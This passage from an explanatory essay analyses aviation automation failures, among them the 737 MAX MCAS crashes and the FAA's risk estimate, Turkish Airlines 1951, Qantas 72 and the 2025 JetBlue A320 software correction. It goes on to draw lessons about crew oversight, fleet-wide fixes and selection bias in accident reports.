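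The FAA did not expect those crashes to happen soon. Its analysis covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, far more than were flying at the time. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft flying for the four months between the directive and the second crash would accumulate about 100 aircraft-years. On these assumptions, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1%.

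The risk was still about 50 times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure. At 2,000 flight hours per aircraft each year, the utilisation KNKT assumed, the FAA's estimate equals one crash per 19 million flight hours. Regulators sometimes accept a higher risk for a short time while a manufacturer prepares a correction, because grounding a fleet has costs and a rushed change may introduce another fault. The low expected risk over a few months gave the FAA a reason to let the aircraft fly.

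But the estimate depended heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. If one in ten failed, the same calculation would give 150 crashes instead of 15, and the chance of a crash in those four months would rise to about 10%. The FAA already had some evidence against its assumption. Before the directive, one of two crews had failed to stop MCAS, and the other had needed several minutes. The directive would probably help later crews, but nobody had shown that it would raise their success rate to 99%.

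The second crash was so unlikely under the FAA's estimate that it cast serious doubt on the estimate. The pilots of flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches the directive described but did not regain control of the aircraft. On 13 March, three days after the crash, the FAA grounded the fleet with an emergency order of prohibition (FAA, 2021). The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, limited it to one activation each time the angle became too high, and ensured that pilots could always overcome it with the control column.

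Formal rules for continuous validation could have required an immediate review in response to Lion Air 043's data, but someone would have had to recognise within hours that the data were important. After the crash, the FAA and Boeing knew how the sensor had affected MCAS and had a partial remedy, so a lack of information was no longer the main problem. They still needed a defensible estimate of how well the remedy would work, and they based it on the kind of assumption that the first crash had called into question.

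### A quiet loss of speed near Amsterdam

A less obvious failure had caused another 737 to crash ten years earlier. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet at an actual height of nearly 2,000 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used this altimeter and reduced thrust to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to follow the approach path, so the aircraft lost speed.

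According to the Dutch Safety Board's final report, the reduction to idle thrust initially looked normal because controllers had directed the aircraft onto the approach path from above, so it needed to lose both height and speed. The crew had seen signs of the altimeter fault, including a false landing-gear warning, and their displays showed the autothrottle's mode. But they also had to configure the aircraft and finish a checklist.

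The captain was training the first officer on the route, and a third pilot was in the cockpit to watch for mistakes. None of them acted on the falling speed until the stick shaker came on at about 460 feet, after roughly 100 seconds at idle thrust. The first officer then began to push the thrust levers forward, but as the captain took over, the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back. The captain disconnected it, but full thrust came about nine seconds after the warning began, too late to recover from the stall. The crash killed nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots.

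Unlike the MAX crews, these pilots could easily have overridden the automation, but they first had to notice that the engines were staying at idle when the aircraft no longer needed to slow down. This resembles the unannounced failures in laboratory studies, but the problem was harder to spot because idle thrust looked correct at first, and the pilots had to recognise when it became dangerous.

The Board found that 737 operators had known about unreliable radio altimeters for years, but neither they nor Boeing had recognised the danger clearly enough to prevent the crash. Soon after the crash, Boeing warned operators about the connection between the altimeter and the autothrottle. The FAA did not require replacement autothrottle computers for affected American aircraft until about five years later.

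### False data above the Indian Ocean

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief, false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. The flight-control computers compared readings from the three units and should have rejected the spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced their failure to do so to a rare flaw in this comparison. After rejecting a spike, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when that time ended, they could accept it as real.

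The computers then pitched the aircraft down in response to a stall that did not exist. The aircraft lost 650 feet, then another 400 in a second, smaller pitch-down a few minutes later. The movements injured 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond until the computers stopped commanding the dive.

The crew could not identify the cause during the flight, and false stall and overspeed warnings continued. They declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. They did not need to understand the software to recover, because they had enough height to regain control and then enough time to prepare for landing with systems they no longer trusted.

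This case also shows a limit of voting between sensors. Two of the three units were working, but a timing flaw in the voter's software let a false value through. The Bureau knew of no other such pitch-down in about 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find the flaw.

Within days, Airbus gave crews a temporary procedure for switching off a faulty unit. On 27 December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in a similar way. The crew followed the procedure, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later corrected the flight-control software. The procedure for the MAX did not prevent the second crash, but the A330 crew had a much easier task because they could act before the aircraft began to dive.

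### The A320 correction of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 with 124 people on board pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

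Investigators have not yet published a final cause. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes a defect report in which JetBlue blamed one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help turn pilot and autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. According to the BEA notice, the event probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reports a possible underlying cause from Airbus, which said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need. Charged particles can do this by changing a value in a computer's memory.

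The NTSB's factual report is more cautious. The copy on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, states that Airbus had identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. It does not mention solar radiation and describes the investigation as ongoing. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a repost of the same text, shows that the report was public by late January 2026. The accounts could all be consistent if radiation corrupted data, the software failed to contain the error, and another computer took over, but this sequence remains a hypothesis.

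On 28 November, 29 days after the event and before the investigation was complete, Airbus told airlines to change the ELAC software. EASA and the FAA made the instruction compulsory the same day. Airlines had to make the change before each affected aircraft's next routine flight. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), citing industry sources, reported that this affected about half of the global A320-family fleet.

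Airbus put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000, which is consistent with the worldwide total of more than 11,300 in Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. For about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, airlines could return to an earlier software version, which took around two hours. Hundreds of others were thought to need new hardware. On 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

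Airlines could act this quickly partly because a suitable earlier version existed. The MAX had no earlier version of MCAS that used both sensors. The A320 correction also removed the suspected weakness from the aircraft instead of relying on crews to deal with it. A company that updates a neural network could prepare for a similar emergency by keeping the previous approved version, though this would help only if that version didn't have the same fault.

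### Why some crews recovered

The crews had very different amounts of time, but the ones with the most time did not always recover.

| Flight | Cues to the fault | Time available | Ability to override | Action across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | Strong but conflicting | Minutes, as long as the crew countered MCAS | Good, once the crew identified the right switches | None; the captain's report was incomplete |
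| Lion Air 610 | Strong but conflicting | About nine minutes from the first activation to impact | Good early on; poor after the last activations | New instructions after 9 days |
| Ethiopian 302 | Strong but conflicting; the FAA had described the fault | Less than four minutes from the first activation to impact | Cutout worked, but the crew couldn't trim by hand | US grounding after 3 days |
| Turkish 1951 | Weak until the stall warning | About 100 seconds before the warning; seconds afterwards | Good, if used early enough | Warning within weeks; mandatory US equipment change after about 5 years |
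| Qantas 72 | Sudden movement with an unclear cause | Seconds to respond; about 50 minutes to land | Briefly poor, then adequate | New procedure within days; software change later |
| JetBlue A320 | Sudden movement | 4–5 seconds | The autopilot corrected the movement | Compulsory change after 29 days |

An obvious cue is useful only if it points to the right action. The Lion Air crews knew immediately that something was wrong, but their most prominent warnings concerned stalling and airspeed, not the stabilizer. The Turkish Airlines crew could easily override the automation but had little reason to do so until the stall warning. Adding more alerts to the MAX without helping pilots prioritize them could have made the problem worse.

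The time crews had also depended on what the automation did next. The A330's false commands ended after a few seconds, so the crew had most of an hour to deal with the damage. MCAS kept activating, so the captain of flight 610 had to spend his time countering it instead of finding the cause. A system that makes one error and then stops is easier to supervise than one that repeats it, even if each error is equally large.

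The JetBlue event provides little evidence about human oversight, because the autopilot corrected the movement before the crew needed to. It shows that an automatic backup can limit a fault that develops too quickly for people to diagnose, although 22 people were still hurt. If a neural network could suddenly command a large movement, designers would have more reason to limit the movement than to rely on a pilot to reverse it.

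Fast action across a fleet also depends on what the authority can ask airlines to do. New instructions can reach crews within days but leave the fault in place, while new software can remove the fault but usually takes longer to write and test. In the A320 case, most airlines could remove the fault quickly by reinstalling software that had already been in service. None of these cases shows how quickly a company could find and correct a slow decline in a network's accuracy, since each began with an event that people on board could feel or hear.

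### Why accident reports can't provide a success rate

Investigators choose cases in which something went badly wrong or nearly did. If a crew switches off a faulty function and lands normally, the event may be recorded only as a line in a maintenance log. This nearly happened to Lion Air 043. KNKT considered the flight a serious incident that should have led to an official investigation, but the airline treated the captain's report as a routine defect. Investigators reconstructed the flight in detail only because the aircraft crashed the next day.

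In the older cases too, similar faults had occurred earlier without causing an accident. The Turkish aircraft's recorder showed that the altimeter had caused a similar loss of thrust on two of its previous eight flights, both of which landed safely. Australian investigators found that the data unit on Qantas 72 had failed in a similar way in 2006, without a pitch-down. Investigators found these events because they were searching the history of an aircraft or part that had already been in a serious accident. Similar faults on other aircraft that landed safely could easily have gone unnoticed.

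A hypothetical example shows how selective reporting can hide differences in how well crews handle faults. Suppose one fault occurs 1,000 times and crews handle it successfully 99% of the time, with the other ten cases ending in crashes. A second fault occurs 20 times and crews handle it successfully half the time, so it also leads to ten crashes. If investigators write about every crash and the two most dramatic recoveries, there will be 12 reports on each fault. A reader who counted them would calculate a success rate of 17% for both, when the true rates are 99% and 50%.

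The assumption that 99% of crews would respond successfully was almost certainly wrong for the fault involved in the two MAX crashes. Two crashes would be consistent with that rate if about 200 crews had faced the fault, but nearly 200 unnoticed recoveries are very hard to believe. Boeing told KNKT about only 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. At that frequency, the MAX fleet, which had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash, would have been unlikely to experience even one. The three known flights still can't establish the true success rate for this fault, or the rate for a different fault that gives pilots clearer cues and more time.
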